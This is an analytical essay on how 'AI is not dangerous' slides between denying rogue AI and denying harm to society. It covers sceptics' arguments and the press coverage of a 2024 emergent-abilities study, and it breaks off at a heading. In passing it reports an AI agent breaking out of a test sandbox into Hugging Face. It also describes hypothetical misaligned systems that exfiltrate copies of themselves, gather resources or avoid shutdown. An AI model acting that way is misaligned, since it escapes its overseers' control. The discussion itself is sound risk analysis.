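# Two meanings of "AI is not dangerous": rogue agents and harm to society

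## The two kinds of danger and what equivocation means

People with very different expectations can agree that "current AI is not dangerous" because the sentence has two meanings. It can mean that today's AI systems will not escape human control and act against the people who built them, or that AI will not lead to any disaster in society, whoever or whatever causes it. The second claim is much broader, but writers on AI often support it with evidence that is relevant only to the first. Some people who warn about AI switch meanings in the opposite direction. When challenged about machines seizing control, they respond with the harm that people can do with AI. In these arguments, "AI" mostly means general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and agents, which are programs that companies build on these systems to carry out long computer tasks with little human supervision.

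Two commentators writing in autumn 2026 show how far apart the two meanings can be. Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, assured readers of the business magazine Fortune that no such death is coming and that a "most magical age" is. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, was just as firm about runaway machines, arguing that people who dislike what an AI is doing can turn it off because today's systems need electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans around the clock. But the subtitle adds that AI companies are "reasonably dangerous". Both writers could agree that "current AI is not dangerous", but they would not be endorsing the same claim, since Messer would be making a forecast about society and Gyges a remark about machines.

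### Agent danger, misuse and structural danger

Agent danger is the danger that an AI system causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developers and users did not want. Its extreme form is takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A much less extreme case occurred in July 2026, when an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gyges blames the breach on poor supervision and says that rogue AI does not exist. But the definition of agent danger does not require malice, and poor supervision and an unwanted aim can both help explain the same event.

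*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes nearly the same distinction using the term "misalignment". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The paper defines a misaligned system as one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that training has instilled and even a system that has learned to regard a harmful action as good.

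Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do serious harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2022 experiment that showed how little this can take. Urbina and colleagues set a system for designing medicines to design harmful molecules instead, and it generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. Shah and colleagues count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's wishes. That seems too narrow, because misuse should also include a developer, or a government working with one, using AI to seize power.

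Structural danger is harder to picture because it needs no culprit. It arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea with the example of the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute this reading, but if it is right, the railways helped cause great harm even though they worked as intended.

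Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. AI that tracks submarines and missile launchers well enough could put that ability in doubt. In a crisis, even a government with purely defensive motives would then have a reason to strike first. This could happen without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. Under Shah and colleagues' test, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Gradual disempowerment is a slow form of structural danger in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation.

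"Danger to society" is the danger of a catastrophe brought about through AI, whether or not any AI system acts on its own aims. It covers both misuse and structural danger. A sceptic doubts that AI systems pose a serious agent danger, but may hold any view about the danger to society. Gyges is a sceptic only in this sense. A safety advocate holds that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and argues for action against it.

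These kinds of danger can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that might recruit a criminal to smuggle out a copy of itself, which would combine misalignment and misuse. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the crash looked at first like a technical failure. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off under pressure to impress a new chief executive with a smooth ride. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to argue that how a harm is classified often depends on how far back one traces its causes.

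An AI can also cause harm without being misused or pursuing an unwanted aim. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs repair. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake and expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Other sources, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, classify such errors differently.

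| | Agent danger | Misuse | Structural danger | Honest error by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | accident | misuse | structure | accident |
| Shah and colleagues | misalignment | misuse | structural risks | mistakes |
| Swoboda and colleagues | AI with goals against human interests | accidents and misuse | no separate heading | accidents and misuse |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | loss of control, under "malfunctions" | malicious use | systemic risks | reliability, under "malfunctions" |

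One scheme groups accidents with rogue AI, while another groups them with misuse. "Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for the effects of widespread AI use across society and the economy, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which could include a takeover.

### Extreme, catastrophic, existential

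Other terms describe how severe the harm is, whatever its cause. "Extreme" has no settled threshold. "Catastrophic" usually means harm on a vast scale from which humanity might still recover. "Existential" means human extinction or, in the wider sense that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses, a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

Few people keep to this scale. Swoboda and colleagues found both critics and advocates blurring the terms. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini moves in the book *Unmasking AI* from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without marking the steps, and the AI executive Aidan Gomez uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. On the other side, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023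 article, and an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses two of the terms without saying how they differ. These few chosen texts show that both sides do this, but they cannot establish how common it is.

As a remedy, Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential" for extinction, arguing that the present debate is mostly about extinction. But a permanent dictatorship resting on AI, or a takeover that left people alive, would be existential in the wide sense and not in the narrow one. Adopting the narrow sense therefore makes "AI is not an existential risk" easier to defend, even though the risks are the same. It seems better to keep the wide sense of "existential" and use "extinction" for the narrow one.

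### Equivocation

Equivocation is using one expression in two senses within an argument, so that support for one sense seems to support the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a familiar specimen: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. "End" first means stopping and then means purpose. Nobody falls for that one. An argument about AI can have the same fault and look respectable:

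1. An AI that people can switch off is not dangerous.
2. People can switch off today's AI.
3. Things that are not dangerous need no new laws.
4. So today's AI needs no new laws.

The first line is plausible if "dangerous" means able to act beyond human control. The third is plausible only if "dangerous" means able to do serious harm in any way, including when the AI is used by a criminal who doesn't want to switch it off.

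Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, argues that the flaw in an equivocal argument is in the speaker's reasons, not the logic. One example is the argument that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles. The argument is formally valid if "bat" has the same meaning throughout, but then nobody has any reason to believe the second premise if "bat" means the animal, or the first if it means the sporting implement. On this account, an equivocator cannot give reasons for all the premises under any one meaning that makes the argument valid.

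A speaker can equivocate even in a single assertion, by intending "AI is not dangerous" as a claim about society when every reason they offer concerns machines escaping control. Someone accused of equivocating can respond by keeping to one meaning and supporting each premise under it. They could answer the charge about new laws, for example, by using "dangerous" in the broad sense and showing that misuse and structural danger are under control as well. Because the words alone don't show which meaning is being supported, one has to ask for the speaker's reasons.

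### The motte and the bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) described a way of holding a position that often relies on equivocation, and named it after a kind of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark, damp and very hard to capture. The bailey is the surrounding land, where people want to live, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. When heavily attacked, the defenders retreat to the tower, wait for the attackers to give up, and then return to the land. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim that someone wants to hold but can barely defend, and the motte is a modest claim that is easy to defend but not very interesting.

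Shackel was writing against postmodernist philosophy. The simplest case in the paper is the ambiguous slogan, in which "an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". For example, Berger and Luckmann called their 1967 book *The Social Construction of Reality*, but explained early on that they meant the construction of belief. Scott Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), which helped to popularise the idea, describes it as a sequence. Someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged and insists that they meant it all along, then resumes the bold claim when the challenger has left. In one of Alexander's examples, which is close to the subject of this report, some people predict a "singularity" with certainty because the word only means a time when technology has become unimaginably different, but everywhere else they use it for a specific and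 far less certain scenario of runaway machine intelligence.

Many people now speak of the motte and bailey fallacy. Shackel prefers "doctrine" because a fallacy is a bad argument, and a body of claims is not an argument. Someone commits a fallacy when they exploit the doctrine, most crudely by reasoning "motte, therefore bailey". The retreat doesn't always involve a word with two meanings, since a speaker can retreat from one plainly worded claim to another.

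### The slide in symbols

Let A stand for "an AI system pursuing unwanted aims will cause a catastrophe", M for "misuse of AI will cause one" and S for "structural effects of AI will cause one". A sceptic who establishes "not A" has not established "not (A or M or S)", which also requires "not M" and "not S". Similarly, a safety advocate who establishes "A or M or S" has not established A.

Both inferences fail in a possible world where A is false and M is true. In that world, "not A" holds but a catastrophe still happens, and "A or M or S" holds even though no machine goes rogue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a milder version of this situation. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but it also recorded that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations.

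Both inferences are valid in reverse. "Not (A or M or S)" entails "not A", and A entails "A or M or S". In each case the bailey entails the motte, which may be why retreating to the motte feels honest to the person doing it. Someone who has said that AI will bring no catastrophe of any kind is committed to saying that no AI will go rogue and cause one.

"Not A" does not entail that AI is safe, but it is still relevant. How reassuring it is depends on how much of the total danger was agent danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a probability of 1%, M and S have 5% each, and the three are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10.7%. A proof that A is impossible would lower it only to 9.75%. If A had started at 20%, the same proof would have lowered the total from about 28% to 9.75%.

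Independence is doubtful. Some arguments against agent danger, such as those from limits on what AI can do, may lower M and S as well. Others may raise M, since an AI that reliably does as it is told is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) takes both dangers seriously and argues that many current techniques for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people give it) plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

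### When the charge is fair

An accusation of motte and bailey is easy to make, but it is fair only under certain conditions. The same speaker must have asserted both claims, and a bold tone does not count as asserting the bold one. The speaker must also have returned to the bold claim after retreating to the modest one, without offering a new argument for it.

The return to the bold claim matters most, because retreating from it is often the right thing to do. Someone who says that AI is harmless, hears about chemical weapons, and from then on says only that no AI will go rogue has changed their mind, as people should when the evidence is against them. Someone who retreats and later returns to the bold claim with better evidence isn't equivocating either.

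Headlines are a problem for the second condition because editors often write them. Even a headline the writer chose is poor evidence of what the writer asserts. Quoting only the title of Messer's article would make it seem that Messer predicted the death of humanity.

It is harder to accuse a group of equivocation than a single person. Shackel holds that people who declare their adherence to one doctrine can be criticised together when some of them advance the bailey under cover of others who defend the motte. That is reasonable for a school with a shared creed, but neither AI sceptics nor people who worry about AI have one. A critic who combined Messer's forecast of a magical age with Gyges's point about the plug could construct a motte and bailey that no one has ever held. Alexander describes a related fault, the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative opponent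 and treats the whole side as beaten.

Correctly accusing someone of equivocation does not settle whether AI is dangerous. The argument "no AI is going rogue, so AI will bring no catastrophe" is a bad one, but its conclusion may still be true. Pointing out the shift in meaning removes one reason to believe that conclusion, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

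## Sceptics who reject rogue AI but fear who will control it

Some well-known sceptics do not expect AI systems to turn against humanity, but do expect people and companies to cause serious harm with AI. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs.

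Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. That is true of the danger from rogue agents, but much less true of the danger to society. In a 2023 post on X, LeCun told Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the doomsday scenarios they feared were "preposterous". According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he warned in the same post that the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI. He expected this if governments restricted open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. A handful of American and Chinese companies would then own the platforms, putting democracy and cultural diversity at great risk, which he said "keeps me up at night".

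Neither of LeCun's views has changed much. He was already calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, and in October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. At VivaTech 2026, a French technology fair, he again raised his fear about who will control AI. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his argument that AI assistants will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive, and that every assistant has a bias, as every newspaper does. LeCun said that democracy "is in big trouble" unless people can choose among many assistants built on an open model.

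These two positions are compatible. A company could use an assistant to shape what a whole country reads even if the assistant had no aims of its own and was not especially intelligent.

### Why they expect AI to stay under control

LeCun's main argument is that people fear clever machines because they assume that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, which he says is "not even true for humans". In *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, Tangermann quotes LeCun's example that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

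LeCun made the case at greater length in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to break the interview down into separate premises. In this reconstruction, he argues that intelligent systems need not have a drive for power and that designers can control how they behave. He also argues that human-level AI will arrive through gradual progress in several abilities, not as a single event, which leaves time to add safeguards. He compares this to jet engines, which became safe through decades of small improvements.

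A safety advocate can accept the point about Einstein, because the more common worry is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. Truong and colleagues found this reasoning in 14 arguments from 12 podcast guests, more than any other pessimistic argument about control. LeCun's answer is to build systems that can act only within set objectives and guardrails, so the disagreement is about engineering. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the same podcast, believes that nobody can control a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) and that a single failure could be irreversible. The comparison with jet engines works only if the early failures of AI are small enough to learn from.

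LeCun also thinks today's systems are less clever than they look. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart". At VivaTech he granted that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but he saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. This argument seems the weaker part of his case, since AMI Labs is working on an alternative that he hopes will surpass language models. If it succeeds, their limits will no longer be a reason not to worry, and his case will depend on his claims about motives and design.

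Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Berkeley, goes further and treats superintelligence as a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026). According to Jordan, Hinton reasons that we have worked out how the brain learns, that we can reproduce it in silicon, that we can then make as many copies as we like, and that pooling what the copies learn gives exponential growth. Jordan says that none of these steps is credible, but in that answer he does not explain why. At least the third step looks easy to defend, because copying software is routine.

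Much of what Jordan and LeCun say is about the people giving the warnings. Jordan describes them as naive 25-year-olds who have never built a product for real customers, and LeCun says that people in AI safety usually have "an agenda to push". This might help explain why the fear has spread, but not whether it is justified. Their view of the summer's incidents is more relevant. Both blame bad engineering for cases such as the Hugging Face breach, which LeCun attributes to leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their agents.

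The most detailed argument against the risk of human extinction from AI is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all based in Montreal or at Google. The four researchers grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI could exist, and ask how it would kill everyone. They first reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

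When one species does destroy another, Richards and colleagues continue, it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes its victims, or ruins their environment. They then try each route on AI:

- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. It could do without them only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and all the logistics in between. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each step towards such an economy gives people a chance to intervene.
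- AI cannot hunt people. It could kill very large numbers if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such systems first, and these would be dangerous even with a stupid AI in charge.
- AI's effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build and how they power them.

The obvious reply is that a superintelligent AI could persuade people to build the power stations or launch the weapons for it. Richards and colleagues recommend working on manipulation that already exists, such as scams that use AI. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the persuasion would fail.

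A larger gap is that the argument concerns extinction, but an AI could take over without killing anyone. A system that needed humans to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues say that extinction by a rogue AI is "not an impossibility", but too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

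Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different kind of argument, about speed, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They do not mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as it is usually conceived, incoherent.

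Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption. Methods can improve quickly, but the other two stages are slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, although the warning was meant to come before treatment. Electricity, similarly, did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those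 figures are now more than two years old, so the comparison with electricity is probably the stronger evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, giving institutions time to adapt. They expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI. They think this holds however fast the methods improve, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence against that last claim, since the agents got out of a developer's own test environment and no customer had to adopt anything first.

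Narayanan and Kapoor call this forecast their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median forecast can be right even if there is a substantial chance of something much worse, and safety advocates are mostly concerned with that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor do plan for it to some extent by recommending that societies make themselves resilient to catastrophic risks in general.

### What they fear instead

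These sceptics agree fairly closely about what will not happen, but they differ a great deal about the harms that might.

Richards and colleagues say that AI could accidentally contribute to the deaths of many people, "potentially even millions", for instance if a country built it into an automated nuclear strike system and it behaved unexpectedly. They also call mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility". Their list of more likely harms includes mass surveillance, economic disruption, the concentration of wealth and power, and poorly designed systems in critical roles. They put people using AI to manipulate other people near the top, and warn that AI able to manipulate humans could help to break down democracy. They doubt that such harms would be existential but consider them "certainly bad enough". In the notation of the previous section, they consider A very unlikely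 but take both M and S seriously.

LeCun has a narrower fear, that control of AI by a few companies would damage democracy and culture. He calls this a disaster, but he does not claim that it would be permanent or kill anyone. The danger is structural, though he also blames particular people. In the 2023 post, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would favour their own firms.

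LeCun is much more relaxed about misuse by outsiders. At VivaTech he dismissed frightening security scenarios by recalling that email brought spam and scams, "and we fixed those too" (French Tech Journal's paraphrase). He compared people who want to restrict language models with the authorities who resisted the printing press. His remedy for concentrated power is openness, but an open model is available to everyone, including criminals. If misuse is like spam, openness does little harm. Yampolskiy compares publishing advanced models with handing out nuclear weapons, and if he is right, LeCun's remedy for concentrated power would greatly increase the danger of misuse.

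LeCun still makes the argument he made in 2023, although he has left Meta and the company has become less open. It is therefore harder now to suspect him of speaking for Meta, whose strategy in 2023 depended on releasing open models. He does have a new stake in the argument, because he promotes Project Tapestry, a scheme for building an open model jointly.

Narayanan and Kapoor single out as likely the kind of inequality that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies. They also treat accidents, arms races and misuse as real risks, but they worry at least as much about the wrong response. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

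Jordan's complaints are milder still, and none of them describes a catastrophe. He thinks science fiction now dominates public debate and that this is very harmful, especially for young people. He accuses AI companies of wanting total control over their own regulation, and of preparing to excuse missed targets by telling shareholders they were busy saving humanity. He even expects the market to solve the problem that worries LeCun most, a few companies controlling AI. He thinks that businesses would rather run AI themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) now let them do it. He also thinks the two American companies could collapse without bringing down the economy.

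Some of these writers also claim that attention to rogue AI makes the other harms worse. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited time. They think putting extinction first may hinder work on known harms, but not the other way round. Their example is a limit on open models, which might make sense against a runaway AI but could make the industry less transparent and help monopolies. The example is reasonable and shows that the two aims can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do.

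They also compare the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. This is a fair objection to multiplying a minute probability by an infinite loss. But it doesn't apply to someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10%, because a 10% chance of losing control of the future would justify a lot of effort on any ordinary calculation.

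### Denying both dangers without equivocating

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, denies both that AI will go rogue and that it will harm society. He published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, summed up its message as a plea to stop "freaking out". According to a summary by NAB Amplify, Andreessen denies that AI poses the dangers familiar from films and that it will destroy jobs. The blog Disconnect, which is hostile to him, also says he rejects both the threat to humanity and the idea that AI will worsen social problems.

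Andreessen's sweeping denial does not equivocate, because he addresses the fears one at a time. On jobs, he argues that technology raises productivity and so stimulates growth and employment, whether or not machines have aims. On extinction, Truong and colleagues record that he disagrees with the safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky about, among other things, whether the argument for the risk is coherent and open to disproof. That objection is unrelated to jobs. He would be equivocating if he offered the absence of robot uprisings as evidence that workers have nothing to worry about.

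Either argument could still be wrong. In their first analysis, Truong and colleagues found that most disagreements over jobs began with different views of cause and effect. About 70% of those were about whether the history of earlier technologies is a reliable guide to AI. Someone who doubts that it is can reject Andreessen's economics without taking any view on rogue AI.

### How common this kind of scepticism is

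Truong and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often people are calm about AI agents but concerned about human beings. It analyses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often last two or three hours. The first version of the study covered 463 transcripts from 2018 to April 2025. One language model divided each transcript into topics. Two others independently summarised what the guest said about AI's risks and split it into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion, the stated premises and any unstated premises the argument needed. The first model then chose between the two analyses or merged them. The models also labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

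A revised version has a larger sample, with 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Its catalogue groups the chains by the question they answer. The two sides divide as follows on whether the risk lies in human misuse or in autonomous AI.

| | Chains | What they argue |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 8 | The danger is human misuse, because AI is a tool without a will of its own |
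| Optimists | 4 | The real risk is that AI amplifies social and economic harms such as fraud, bias and unemployment |
| Pessimists | 7 | Concentrated AI power could allow authoritarian control, perhaps permanently |
| Pessimists | 9 | Other dangers, including malicious users, military robots and the early release of open models |

In 12 of the optimists' chains, the danger is misuse or social harm. This is a minority view even among optimists, who gave 29 chains about whether engineers can control AI's motives and behaviour and 21 about how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge.

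The eight chains about misuse count as optimistic, yet Truong and colleagues end their summary of them by saying that "civilizational danger" comes from human misuse. A guest who feared a permanent dictatorship maintained by AI would count as a pessimist, even if they thought rogue AI was impossible. The catalogue puts LeCun's chief worry on the pessimists' side and his argument against extinction on the optimists' side. A single scale from optimism to pessimism can't represent someone who holds both views, so the figure of 12 probably understates how common the combination is.

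Fridman's guests do not represent any wider population, and about 88% of those in the first version were men. The main check on the language models was whether they agreed with one another. Some results also changed a great deal between versions. The share of disagreements about existential risk traced to differing definitions fell from 17% in the first analysis to 4% in the revised tables. In both, the most common source of disagreement was cause and effect, such as whether careful design can keep an advanced system under control.

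## How denying rogue AI turns into saying AI is safe

A sceptic who carefully denies only one danger of AI can still be quoted as denying all of them. The meaning of a claim often changes as it passes from researchers to a press office and then to journalists. In August 2024, a finding about how language models solve short written tasks passed along this route and became the headline claim that AI is not a catastrophic threat to humans.

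The finding came from *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Sheng Lu, Iryna Gurevych, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and two colleagues. Gurevych, a computer scientist in Darmstadt, led the work with Tayyar Madabushi, who is based in Bath.

### What the experiments tested

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody can predict it simply by extending the smaller models' results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If addition can appear so suddenly, planning or deception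 might too, and developers might not notice until people were already using the model.

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) describes a prompt that gives 1 + 3 as 5 and 7 + 12 as 20, then asks for 8 + 3. The model answers 12 because it follows the pattern in the examples, which add one to the correct total.

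Lu and colleagues suspected that in-context learning was behind the emergent abilities. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on tasks phrased as instructions, made this harder to test, because afterward a model can often do a task without any examples. The team therefore had two hypotheses, according to heise online's *Study*. The first was that in-context learning explained all the emergent abilities researchers had observed. The second was that instruction tuning led models to use in-context learning implicitly and did not give them a new ability to reason.

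The team ran about 1,000 experiments, testing 20 models from four families (GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA) on 22 tasks, with and without examples in the prompt. The Tom's Guide article *Don’t worry AI won’t kill off humanity* describes some of the tasks, including keeping track of shuffled objects, making logical deductions and working out whether a car or the bug that hits its windscreen accelerates more. An earlier version of the paper covered 18 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters.

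Without examples or instruction tuning, the models did little better than guessing. Of the 14 tasks that earlier researchers had classed as emergent, only two still looked emergent under those conditions. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, where Berti and colleagues attributed the models' success to memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. The instruction-tuned models could do more without examples, but mostly the same tasks that other models could do with examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that both groups were relying on the same mechanism. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since both groups might succeed at the same tasks because those tasks are easier.

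### From the paper to the headlines

One way an AI agent could become dangerous is if a model, as it grows larger, gains a dangerous skill that nobody foresaw. These results are evidence that this had not happened in the models tested. But a model could also pursue unwanted aims using skills its developers gave it on purpose, and the experiments did not measure aims.

The researchers also did not measure misuse. If anything, their finding is slightly worrying in that respect, because a criminal can supply clear instructions and good examples as easily as anyone else. Tom's Guide reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not studied misuse or ruled out an existential threat from future AI systems. Even so, the abstract of the earlier version already presented the results as alleviating safety concerns about the use of these models.

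The press release from the University of Bath (2024) went much further. It claimed that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and concluded that they pose no existential threat to humanity. The experiments tested what finished models could do with a prompt, not whether a system could keep learning from its work or whether such a system would be dangerous. The results offer some reassurance about extinction caused by a model with unforeseen skills, but none about people using AI to maintain a permanent dictatorship, which is also an existential threat in the wide sense.

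The release then called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". "Predictable" is the best supported of these words, because Lu and colleagues had offered an explanation for apparently unpredictable jumps in ability. "Controllable" is supported only in that the models depend on their users' instructions, which gives little protection if the user is a criminal. Most readers would take "safe" to mean safe for society as well, which the experiments do not support. The result also covers only 20 models, while "inherently" makes it a claim about the technology in general.

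In the next paragraph, the University of Bath reported the team's conclusion that companies could keep deploying language models "without safety concerns, though the technology can still be misused". The two halves of that statement are consistent only if misuse is not a safety concern. Some engineers use "safety" to refer only to accidents and malfunctions, but few readers of a press release will know that.

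TU Darmstadt's release, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), was more cautious. It reported "no evidence" of models developing generally intelligent behaviour, but did not call them safe. A skill that today's models show no evidence of could still appear next year, a possibility left open by the "(yet)" in the title.

Some journalists then widened the claim again. Tom's Guide told readers in its headline not to worry because AI won't kill off humanity, although the study was about language models and the researchers had left the question of future systems open. Inquirer's headline, *AI systems are not a catastrophic threat to humans*, also replaced "existential" with "catastrophic", which makes the denial much stronger. If someone used AI to make a chemical weapon and killed a million people, that headline would be false, but the claim that language models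 pose no existential threat could still be true.

New Atlas presented "controllable, predictable and safe" as the researchers' words, though the release did not attribute the phrase to anyone. New Atlas also said that the danger is never the machines, only the people who program and control them. That reasonably summarises what many sceptics believe, but the experiments did not study the motives of machines or people.

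Both universities quoted Gurevych as saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Gurevych explained that the team had shown that the evidence did not support the emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with particular threats. The experiments match that claim well. They give much less support to Gurevych's other claim, that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all", because the team tested models that had already finished training. In the University of Bath release, the whole statement comes in the last paragraph, long after the word "safe" appears.

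### What the researchers can say in their defence

The researchers could reply, largely correctly, that they were answering a question about extinction. Well-known scientists were warning that language models might develop hazardous abilities and threaten humanity's existence, and the team had been asked to comment for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Answering a question about extinction does not mean denying every other danger.

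Tayyar Madabushi also mentioned misuse in the press release, naming fake news and fraud as problems that need attention. Tayyar Madabushi (2025) repeated the denial in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, but wrote that the threat fake news poses to democracies "cannot be overstated". Tayyar Madabushi therefore doubts the danger from rogue agents but worries about harm to society. The denial and the warning are consistent only if "existential" means extinction or takeover, because a threat to democracy that literally could not be overstated might be existential in the wide sense.

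Another defence is that other people wrote the headlines. This works well for "catastrophic", which appears nowhere in the university's release, but less well for "safe" and "without safety concerns", which journalists copied from the release.

Together these replies rebut an accusation of motte and bailey. The release contained both a bold claim and an admission that people can misuse the models, but nobody retreated from the bold claim when challenged and then returned to it. Tayyar Madabushi's 2025 post did not repeat the claim that the models are safe. The simpler problem is that the release used "safe" in a wide sense after giving evidence only for a narrow one.

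Advice about policy shifts in a similar way. In 2024, Tayyar Madabushi said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats. That position leaves room for laws against fraud. Tayyar Madabushi later advised governments to focus on existing threats, such as fake news, rather than hypothetical future risks for which there is no evidence. But the misuse of more capable models is also a future risk, and a study of whether language models acquire skills unexpectedly cannot show that governments should ignore that risk.

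### How the forecast about reasoning fared

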